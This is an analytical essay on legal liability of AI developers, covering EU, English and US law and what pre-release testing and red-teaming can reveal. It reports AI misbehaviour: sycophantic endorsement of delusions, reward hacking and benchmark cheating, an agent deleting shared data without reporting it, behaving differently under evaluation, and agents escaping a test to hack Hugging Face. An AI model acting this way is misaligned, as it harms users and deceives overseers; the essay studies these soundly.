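The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules and expressly includes software among products. DataGuidance, a legal information service, notes that a recital in the directive's explanatory preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account any ability to keep learning after release. If a deployer builds a developer's defective model into its own app, both companies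 can be liable.

The new Directive keeps the development-risk defence but changes its timing. The maker must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on the market or "during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A maker that can still supply updates has control in this sense, so the period may last for years.

The word "or" leaves room for argument. Suppose a developer releases the assistant in January 2027, when nobody could have discovered the failure. Researchers describe the failure publicly in June, and the man comes to harm in September. The developer's lawyers could say that the state of knowledge in January is enough for the defence. The family would have the better argument, because other parts of the Directive extend the developer's responsibility past the release date. Courts must assess the product's safety as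 of when it left the maker's control. A maker also can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after release, if the cause was an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within its control.

The Directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must also presume whichever of these the claimant has shown to be likely. The company may rebut these presumptions, but a developer that withheld its test reports would have difficulty doing so.

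Member states may keep existing national laws that deny makers the development-risk defence. They may also remove the defence for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies it, so a government could try to abolish it for some kinds of AI.

The Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states must have national laws ready by 9 December. Many have been slow. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted draft bills in only about a third of them in June. The *PLD implementation tracker* reports that the German government adopted a draft bill in December 2025 that follows the Directive closely. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* reported that France and Spain had not started by the end of that year. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026)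 noted five days before the deadline that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament.

These delays affect victims because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country without a new law, the family would have to sue under the old one, and judges would interpret it in line with the Directive as far as the old law's wording allowed. Products that reached the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules in any case, so lawyers may argue about whether an update to an older model creates a new product.

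The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Knowledge that the court attributes to the maker | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| *Borel* | What an expert would know after following the research and testing the product | The claimant, though the maker must show that its own efforts matched its duty |
| *Beshada* | Every danger, even one that nobody could have discovered | Nobody, because knowledge is irrelevant |
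| *Feldman* | Whatever was reasonably available or obtainable, including complaints | The maker must prove that the information was out of reach |
| *Anderson* | Whatever the best prevailing science knew or could have discovered | The claimant |
| *Vassallo* and section 2(c) | What an expert would foresee and reasonable testing before sale would reveal | Normally the claimant |
| Directive 2024/2853 | Whatever the most advanced accessible knowledge could reveal, probably until the maker gives up control | The maker must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect |

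### Is a model a product?

US courts have not settled whether these rules apply to AI models. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, or anything else that people distribute and use in a similar enough way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms and ate poisonous ones, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's ideas as a product. A developer could argue that its assistant likewise supplies only words. The family would answer that the developer designed and sold the system that produced the words, and that the fault lies in how that system behaves.

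The cases that *Feldman* reviews suggest that providing a service would not by itself exempt an assistant's developer from strict liability. New Jersey courts refused to hold a dentist strictly liable when a needle broke in a patient's jaw, because a dentist is paid for professional skill. But they applied strict liability to a beauty salon whose permanent wave gave a customer dermatitis. A company that sells the same assistant to millions of people looks more like a manufacturer than a dentist, although the assistant's medical advice may resemble a doctor's.

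Sharkey (2024) argues in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* that product law can handle systems that change as they learn, since it already deals with drugs whose risks emerge in use. She also describes a case about social media platforms' alleged harm to young users, in which a federal judge in California compared each function of the platforms with a physical product. The judge allowed claims about the lack of parental controls and screen-time limits to proceed. A court could similarly treat an assistant's memory, or its failure to suggest breaks, as a product feature without deciding whether each of its sentences is one.

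Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to product law. He considers negligence flexible enough for a technology with so many uses, and better at accounting for benefits to people other than the buyer. He also sees gaps in product law, for instance where a company uses a model only internally. But he would borrow one rule from product law. If a model plainly violated legitimate expectations of safety, or did something closely comparable to a crime, the claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The European presumption of a defect after an "obvious malfunction" has a similar effect.

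For a claim about a missing warning, the choice between the two may matter less than it seems, because most American states require actual or constructive knowledge under either. It matters more where product law makes the developer prove its ignorance, as in New Jersey, or lets the claimant rely on what consumers expect. In Europe the Directive has largely settled the question for physical and psychological injury, but it does not cover harms such as a false accusation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring such rules back.

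## Does a model's unpredictability excuse its developer?

Under most of these rules, a developer is not liable for a failure that nobody could have discovered. An asbestos maker that used this defense had to support it with the history of medical research. An AI developer can also argue that its product is unpredictable by nature, because even the engineers who train a language model can't tell what it will reply to a message nobody has sent before.

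### The case for excusing the developer

Abungu traces this argument through a decade of legal scholarship. In 2018 Yavar Bathaee pointed out that AI models find patterns in huge amounts of data, relate more variables than anyone can picture, and arrive at solutions that people would not think of. He asked how a court could expect a reasonable person to foresee what a system will do if the people who built it cannot. Matthew Scherer had reasoned similarly in 2016. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland added that if nobody can forecast all the ways a system might cause harm, nobody can know which tests or safeguards would be enough, so a company might work diligently and still be surprised.

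The developer of a general-purpose model also has to anticipate what strangers will use it for. In the long-conversation example, the developer's lawyer could say that no engineer could have predicted the sentence about the poisonous doctors, and that the same message might have drawn a different reply on another day. Both claims may be true, and it seems unfair to blame people for a danger they could not have foreseen.

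But the argument holds only if foreseeing a harm requires foreseeing the output that caused it. In *Hughes*, the case of the boy and the paraffin lamp, the court did not require the defendants to foresee exactly how the boy would be burned.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The most prominent recent support for developers comes from England. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, applies existing law to harm that nobody caused deliberately. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published it on 7 July 2026. The statement does not bind judges, but few AI cases have reached the English courts, and lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expect it to be influential.

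The taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, this is because such a model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that a particular one was foreseeable.

As Bristows' *Can AI be sued* describes the point, "insufficiently tested" refers to missing tests by a company further down the supply chain, such as one that builds an application on the model. On this reading, a developer does not benefit from failing to test its own model. If a clinic used a general chatbot to calculate drug doses without checking its arithmetic, the clinic could not easily pass the blame to the chatbot's developer.

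A developer may still owe a duty where a foreseeable use leads to foreseeable harm, as Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI*. The man in the long-conversation example was talking to an assistant about his life, and OpenAI had said in 2025 that many people did this. The variety of possible uses therefore does little to excuse his assistant's developer.

The taskforce is also stricter about harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously. It considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). It compares such a system to a child. An adult whose carelessness allows a child to cause harm usually remains responsible, even if the child acted deliberately.

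Yet Mandagere reports that the taskforce thinks a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict. The developer would rely on this passage, and the family on the one about kinds of act. *Hughes* favours the family, because the court treated the manner in which the injury happened as unimportant once the kind of injury was foreseeable.

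The taskforce compares a developer whose AI system is misused by criminals to a knife maker. A knife maker knows that some buyers will stab people but is generally not liable, because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation. An AI developer is in a similar position unless its system was obviously dangerous, or it could and should have prevented the misuse. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison because a misused model could do far more damage than a knife. The comparison also does not cover the man who stopped taking his medicine, since he was not misusing anything.

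Unpredictability matters more in England than in the European Union because English product law gives an injured user less protection. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission is reviewing that limit, but for now someone injured by a chatbot usually has to prove fault or bear the loss.

A court can find a developer at fault without predicting the model's outputs. The taskforce suggests that where software has learned its behaviour, judges will concentrate on the data the developer gave it and how the developer tested the results. This partly answers Benhamou and Ferland, because an expert can say which tests a competent developer would have run, even if neither the expert nor the developer could have guaranteed that those tests would be enough.

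### Is the general kind of harm enough?

Several American scholars would reject unpredictability as an excuse without changing much law. According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil accepts that some failures are hard to foresee, including misuse by malicious people and complex cases in which a model departs from what its developer intended. But his proposal, which concerns proximate cause, would hold the developer liable if it should have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Herbosch (2025) reaches a similar position through economic analysis in *Liability for AI Agents*. He thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user would have foreseen the category of harm, and that negligence law needs targeted refinements rather than replacement.

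A safeguard for long conversations protects everyone who has them, so a developer can add it without knowing which conversations will go wrong. Being unable to predict the model's exact words is therefore a poor reason for omitting the safeguard.

As in *The Wagon Mound*, the category of foreseeable harm can't be too general. If it were enough that an AI system might foreseeably injure somebody, the requirement would no longer separate careful companies from careless ones.

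Proving that a developer could foresee a general danger also does not establish what it should have done about it. An essay in the magazine Noema argues that, under current US law, developers are liable only if they omit a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. A company that runs all the standard tests would probably escape liability for a scam committed with its model, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail. A plaintiff who proves that the harm was foreseeable can therefore still fail to prove that the developer breached its duty of care.

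California's AB 316 rules out one version of the excuse by preventing anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the system acted autonomously. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes the law as a ban on autonomy as a standalone defence. On that reading, a developer could still argue that it took reasonable care and that the harm was unforeseeable.

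### Single outputs and failure rates

Even if a developer cannot predict every reply its model will give, it might know more than that something will go wrong. It might know the types of failure the model is prone to and how often each occurs, just as a bottling company can estimate how many bottles will burst without knowing which ones.

In the long-conversation example, the total number of failures can be predictable. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, averaging 250 a day, the standard deviation, which measures how much the daily number varies, is about 16, the square root of 250. The daily number would fall between 219 and 281 on roughly 19 days in 20. Insurers set premiums in much the same way, by estimating total claims without knowing which houses will burn down.

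So "we could not have predicted this reply" is a bad answer to the family if the developer knew the rate or should have measured it. But a real rate may be much less steady than this invented one. Measurements of GPT-4o from March 2025, for example, would have been a poor guide to its behaviour after the April update. Failures may also cluster, for instance if a prompt that causes one becomes popular.

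A more basic problem is that nobody can count a type of failure until someone has described it. Yao takes seriously the view that failures are foreseeable as a class even when single instances are not. That view is convincing for a familiar class such as invented citations, but less so for a type of failure nobody has seen, because the class might have to be as broad as "the model does something its developer did not want". The assistant's developer might therefore have a real defence if no one had yet thought of delusions in long conversations, though it would have to explain what it had done to look for new types of failure.

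### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu rejects the assumption that unpredictability is simply a fact about AI. He writes about autonomous agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human supervision. He builds on work by Andrew Selbst and others about abstraction, the engineer's habit of describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how they are related. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, treats water and beans as inputs and ignores where they come from.

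On this account, AI developers left out predictability when they chose transformers, networks with billions of interacting parameters, over decision trees or written rules, whose workings people can follow. They chose transformers because they perform better. Many also chose reinforcement learning, in which the developer decides what to reward and the model learns how to earn it. With these methods, the developer can't specify what the model will do in every situation. Abungu thinks it would be unjust for a company to accept this unpredictability in exchange for better performance and then use it as a defence. He notes that US courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose own conduct made evidence hard to obtain.

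The most serious of the three counterarguments Abungu considers is that abstraction may hide some features of a system but does not make it unpredictable. On this view, the unpredictability comes from the technology itself, such as abilities that emerge unexpectedly in larger models, and from the limits of what designers can know. Abungu finds this persuasive but incomplete. He regards deep learning as a continuation of abstraction into very complex systems. He believes that developers could make their models much less opaque by thinking more about what their designs leave out, and that ignoring known risks is also a choice.

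Developers might also cite their spending on interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Abungu replies that this work is often an attempt to repair a problem the companies created by putting performance first. Finally, developers could argue that building models this way must be reasonable because the whole industry does it. He answers that courts have found entire industries' customs inadequate before.

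Abungu's answer to the most serious objection is not fully convincing. No decision tree can converse about whatever a person types, so the realistic alternative to an unpredictable assistant was a much narrower one, or none. He does show that the developer chose to release a product whose behaviour it could not fully predict. That choice is a good reason to expect careful testing and monitoring, but it doesn't prove that the developer could have foreseen a particular type of failure.

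Abungu proposes a fairly modest legal change. It covers only personal injury, which tort law has long treated as more serious than financial loss, and only the judge's decision about duty. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In a state such as New York, where judges look closely at the facts when deciding duty, the developer might get the case dismissed by arguing that nobody could have anticipated this exact error. Abungu would have the judge treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable. In states that already presume a duty but allow exceptions on policy grounds, he would reserve those exceptions for extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security.

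The developer could still argue to the jury that it took reasonable care, or that the harm was too unexpected. Abungu keeps both defences because he thinks juries already treat the two sides fairly. Some critics of removing foreseeability from duty say that people can't take precautions against what they can't foresee. Abungu replies that the change would also help injured people get a hearing and might encourage companies to build more transparent models.

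The family in the long-conversation example would gain little from this reform, because duty is not their main obstacle and the developer would argue unpredictability at the stages Abungu does not change. A neighbour whom the man had attacked would benefit more. An assistant that only talks might not count as an autonomous agent.

### When the model behaves like a wrongdoer

The malfunction doctrine, which Ramakrishnan would borrow from product law, would help the family prove breach. A plaintiff normally needs some evidence of carelessness before a judge will let a jury decide, and Ramakrishnan would accept a model's clearly flawed behaviour as that evidence. In one of his examples, a chatbot agrees with an evidently psychotic user that his mother is conspiring to kill him, and the user then kills her.

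Ramakrishnan expects that such a plaintiff could usually find evidence of carelessness anyway. But the search costs money and its result is uncertain, which lowers the settlement she can get and may deter her from suing. Under his rule she would not need an expert to explain what went wrong inside the model, so the model's opacity would no longer keep her case from reaching a jury.

The rule has two precedents. Many states let a plaintiff use a product's obvious malfunction as evidence that it was defective. In negligence, the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident alone. One version requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which would be hard to meet where a deployer or user helped shape the model's behaviour. Another requires that accidents of that type ordinarily result from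 negligence by someone like the defendant.

Suppose the safeguard for long conversations would have prevented half of the failures. A careful developer would still have had about 125 a day, so a single failure is weak evidence that this developer was careless. It would be much stronger evidence if careful developers had almost eliminated that kind of failure. The jury would also be free to reject the inference of carelessness. Ramakrishnan mentions a tougher version that would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care, but he thinks the milder one would solve most of the problem.

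Ramakrishnan also argues that courts should recognise a duty to take care not to release an agent that commits acts that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them. He draws on a 2023 New York case, *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, in which an investment bank's employee defrauded an outsider. The state's highest court let the claim against the bank proceed because the bank knew, or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. A model's test results are comparable to an employee's record. Researchers have already seen leading models deceive people in tests, so he regards fraud by such models as readily foreseeable.

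### When several parties share the fault

Often more than one company could have foreseen the same general harm. The long-conversation example is harder if the man was using a companionship app that another company had built on the developer's model. Yao points out that general foreseeability can establish that each party owed a duty, but it doesn't settle how a court should divide the fault between them.

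The developer and the app company may also each have held only part of the relevant knowledge. The Future of Life Institute (2023) argued that a developer knows how it tested its system and which data it used, but might not share this with the businesses that operate the system, and that the developer should bear more of the liability in such cases. But the app company knows things the developer may not, including the instructions it gave the model and how its customers use the app. Suppose the developer's tests had shown that the model grows more agreeable as conversations lengthen, while only the app company knew that its customers talked to the model for months. Each could honestly say it had lacked the fact that made the danger obvious. A court that followed *Feldman* would be unlikely to excuse either, since each could have learned the missing fact by asking the other.

 

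In England, the taskforce expects the companies to divide most losses between them by contract. A&O Shearman warn that application developers may become the "squeezed middle", liable to their customers but unable to recover their losses from the company that supplied the model.

In the taskforce's example of a tool for reading medical scans, the developer may owe patients a duty even without a contract if it should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. On this test, responsibility depends partly on whether the person relying on the output could have caught the mistake. The man in the long-conversation example was badly placed to do so because his delusion made the assistant's answer seem right.

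Yao would divide fault by checking the interaction log for where the system departed from what the user had authorised. In one case, reported in March 2026, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Both he and the developer could have foreseen that an agent with permission to negotiate might promise too much, so general foreseeability doesn't help divide fault between them. The log is more useful because it can show whether the agent asked him before committing.

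This method works less well for delusions. The log might show that the man raised the idea of poisoning himself, pressed the assistant to agree and welcomed its answer. In that case, the assistant never departed from what he wanted. The log would show how the conversation went wrong, but establishing what the developer knew would require other evidence.

Mandagere notes that if a company failed to log relevant information it should have recorded, an English court may judge the claimant's evidence generously and the company's critically.

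## How much can testing reveal before release?

Most of the legal rules above treat a developer as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. To apply them to the long-conversation example, a court would need an expert to estimate what testing could have revealed before the assistant's release. That estimate depends on how likely tests are to catch a rare failure, whether the developer thought to look for this kind of failure, and how closely its tests resembled real use.

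### What evaluations and red teaming produce

To run an evaluation, a team defines the behaviour it wants to count precisely enough that two people would usually agree on whether a reply shows it. The team gathers prompts or scripts, runs the model on them, and has people or another model grade the results. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tests. It estimates how often users will meet the failure if the prompts were drawn at random from real conversations. If the team picked difficult prompts instead, the rate is useful mainly for comparing models.

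Grading errors matter more when failures are rare. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. In two million conversations it would raise about 200 false alarms alongside the assistant's ten real failures, and someone would have to read them all.

In a red-team exercise, a tester tries to make the assistant fail in a particular way, such as by agreeing with a delusion. The tester sends a message, reads the reply and adjusts the approach until an attempt succeeds or time runs out. The transcripts can prove that a failure is possible, but the success rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will encounter it, because the tester chose each message to try to cause the failure.

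The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security start-up Gray Swan, includes the results of a red-teaming contest held in November 2026. In the contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, trying to defeat their safeguards. They succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all. If a developer hired one person to attack its model and that person found nothing, the result would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

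### The arithmetic of rare failures

Let p be the chance that a single test reveals the failure. The chance that one test misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding the failure at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the long-conversation example, p is one in 200,000 for a conversation picked at random. With 10,000 conversations, the formula gives a developer about a 5% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A 95% chance would require about 600,000 conversations. At a hypothetical price of 30 cents each, these would cost $180,000, close to the $200,000 assumed earlier for a test.

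Measuring how often a failure occurs takes more testing than seeing it happen. If a model fails once in every 200,000 conversations on average, the developer should expect to see three failures in 600,000 conversations. But if it found exactly three, the true rate could plausibly be anything from one in 970,000 to one in 68,000. To estimate the rate to within roughly 20%, the developer would need to see 100 failures, which would take about 20 million conversations.

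When a test finds no failures, statisticians use the rule of three. If n tests all pass, the highest failure rate that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, is about 3/n. The rule comes from the same formula, since a rate of 3/n would produce a clean result only about 5% of the time. For an assistant with 50 million conversations a day, the figures are:

| Random conversations tested | Chance of finding the failure | Failures a day that a clean result cannot rule out |
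|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1% | 75,000 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 39% | 1,500 |
| 600,000 | 95% | 250 |

A developer that cited 10,000 conversations without a failure as proof of safety would be claiming far too much, because that result is consistent with 60 times as many failures as the assistant actually has.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Finding no failures in ten-minute conversations is evidence only about conversations of that length, which was the problem with the 1945 survey in *Borel*. The tests must also be independent, so 10,000 slight variations on one script provide much less information than 10,000 different conversations.

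### Looking in the right place

A developer can avoid most of this expense if it knows which kind of conversation to test. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a long one with a deluded user, and all the failures happen in this group. The failure rate within the group is then one in 200, and 600 tests are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The 2,000 scripted conversations described in the first section would produce about ten failures.

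To turn that result into an overall rate, the developer also has to know how large the group is. If it believed only one conversation in 10,000 belonged to the group, it would expect 25 failures a day instead of 250. Its simulated users might also give up sooner than real ones, or voice their delusions more plainly. But the targeted test would have shown that the failure exists, which may be all the family needs to prove that it was discoverable.

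Even a test without a single failure can contain a warning. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a safe reply 999 times and a harmful one on the next try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate this for every prompt in a small test, take the ten highest values, and use them to predict how bad the worst prompt will be among a much larger number. The prediction relies on a regular pattern:

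−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here Q(n) is the level of elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, and ln is the natural logarithm. The researchers estimate the constants C and k from the ten worst prompts. Each tenfold increase in n shrinks −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

In a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst might have a 1% chance of producing a harmful behaviour and the tenth worst a 0.1% chance. If this pattern held for larger sets of prompts, the worst of 100,000 would produce the behaviour about 13% of the time, and the worst of a million about 26%. A developer that tried each of the 1,000 prompts once and recorded only passes and failures would probably see no failures and miss this risk.

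Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance. They then used a small sample of requests to forecast the risk in a larger one, and compared the forecast with the actual result. When they forecast the risk among 90,000 requests from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give a developer false confidence. Across all sample sizes, the method's estimates for the worst request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

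Jones and colleagues also varied the instructions that a deployer might give a model, and forecast how likely the worst instructions were to make it choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. Their average error was five percentage points. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open conversation. They also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and never forecast beyond about 1,000 times the scale of the test.

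A developer could instead use a program that keeps altering a prompt until the model fails. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones if it alters the wrong things. If a family's expert found a strange string of characters that made the assistant endorse a delusion, that would not show that a user was likely to type it.

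### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has an older model in use can test a new one on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of users' messages along with the conversation before each, removes identifying details, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counts the known kinds. After the release, the team repeats the count on real traffic to see how well the first count predicted the second.

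The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%.

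The replays predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that its rates would match the previous model's. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers can reduce.

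OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. The assistant in the long-conversation example fails in one of every 200,000 conversations, but each conversation contains many messages. If conversations average ten replies and the assistant confirms the delusion once in each failed conversation, it does so in one reply in two million, far below the limit. If it confirms the delusion 20 times in each failed conversation, the rate is one in 100,000, just above the limit.

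Replaying is also weak in this example because the new model writes only the next reply in a conversation the old model conducted. If the new model would have encouraged the man's delusion from the first hour, the replay would not show where that encouragement would have led. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues did not get meaningfully better estimates by simulating several turns, but they were forecasting ordinary categories of misbehaviour rather than failures that build up over hours.

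### The April 2025 sycophancy update

The failure in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was common, so small samples do not explain why the company missed it. After the rollback, OpenAI described the checks it had in place. Automated evaluations scored each new version on skills such as mathematics and coding, and on chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, although they also covered answers about subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced designers of model behaviour talked to each version in what the company informally called "vibe checks". OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products. The final check was an A/B test with users.

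None of these checks tracked sycophancy. In the formula above, p is the chance that a test produces the failure and somebody records it. If nobody is grading for a behaviour, p is close to zero, and running more tests hardly helps.

The A/B test may have been misleading, because people often like a model that agrees with them, and a more sycophantic version can therefore earn better ratings. Users' ratings had also gone into the update's training, so the company was checking the model partly by a measure that had probably helped to cause the fault. Ratings given just after a reply also can't show how months of agreement affect a user. In its first statement, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

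The expert testers who thought the model was slightly off came closest to finding the problem, but some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and the user trial over the testers.

That criticism is fair, but the testers' remarks were vague, and a company that blocked every version that seemed slightly odd to someone would release very little. The company could have taken another day to find out what felt odd. If, say, a fifth of the model's replies to people seeking approval were sycophantic, grading 14 replies to such people would have given a 95% chance of catching at least one sycophantic reply.

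OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Public use revealed in three days what the checks had missed. Before fully rolling back the update, staff limited the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation. OpenAI has since said that it will sometimes invite volunteers to test a model and give feedback before launch, which might reveal a fault like this while exposing fewer people to it.

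### How tests differ from real use

A model may behave differently in a test because the test looks like one. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of records from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of tests made from replayed conversations as evaluations.

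The evidence is mixed on whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research in which reasoning about being tested reduced a model's covert misbehaviour. It also describes 2026 work by Google DeepMind in which the company's Gemini model took more unethical actions when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle.

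*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in agent safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A developer therefore can't dismiss a bad test result, nor a plaintiff a good one, merely because the model recognised the test.

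Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation. A single task can involve hundreds of calls to software tools, and testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test was meant to predict. Testers therefore simulate the tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents this way. The bank can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and these have caught failed tool calls and a badly configured server. But the tests simulate every tool that would change a record, so they don't show how the bank's own systems respond, how long they take or what lasting effects the agent has.

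More realistic simulations are possible. In Williams and colleagues' study of coding agents, one model simulated the tools' responses and another tried to tell the resulting sessions from real ones. At first, the simulation passed for the real session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

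Tests may also come too late. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A developer of agents may therefore owe care to outsiders before it releases anything.

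Another common weakness is poor elicitation, which means that testers don't try hard enough to bring a behaviour out. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, testers who try it once will almost always record the model as safe, but a user who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting one. Careless grading also hides failures, because a developer that records only whether the model got the right answer will miss any cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined how 22 models reached their answers on a cybersecurity benchmark, and found that more than a third of the successes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. Earlier audits, which covered different models and counted somewhat different things, had found cheating in a few percent of cases at most.

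Finally, the product keeps changing after the tests. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of misbehaviour in a given category typically varied more during a single model's life than from one model to the next. They note that OpenAI had changed system prompts and other settings during that time, and these changes may explain much of the variation. A test report from before the release is therefore weaker evidence of how the product behaved on the day of the man's last conversation, and his family could ask whether the developer had repeated the test since.

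### What outside testers can measure

Most public information about the safety of AI models comes from their developers. Gray Swan launched a tracker on 1 December 2026 to supply independent figures. Its staff write the tests, keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and publish every result. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies a task's scoring without doing the task properly. The benchmark has 25 scenarios and runs each version of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted something another team was still using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and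 its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Such comparisons can matter in court even though the scenarios are artificial. If one company's agent cheats almost 80 times as often as another's on the same tasks, the first company will find it hard to argue that a better agent was impossible to build. Gray Swan also measures sycophancy, so a developer that releases a chatbot now can't say that no test for it exists.

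But a benchmark of this size can't detect a failure that happens once in 200,000 conversations, and outsiders rarely have real conversations to sample. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. An expert witness could use estimates this accurate, but the old conversations may not show how people use assistants today.

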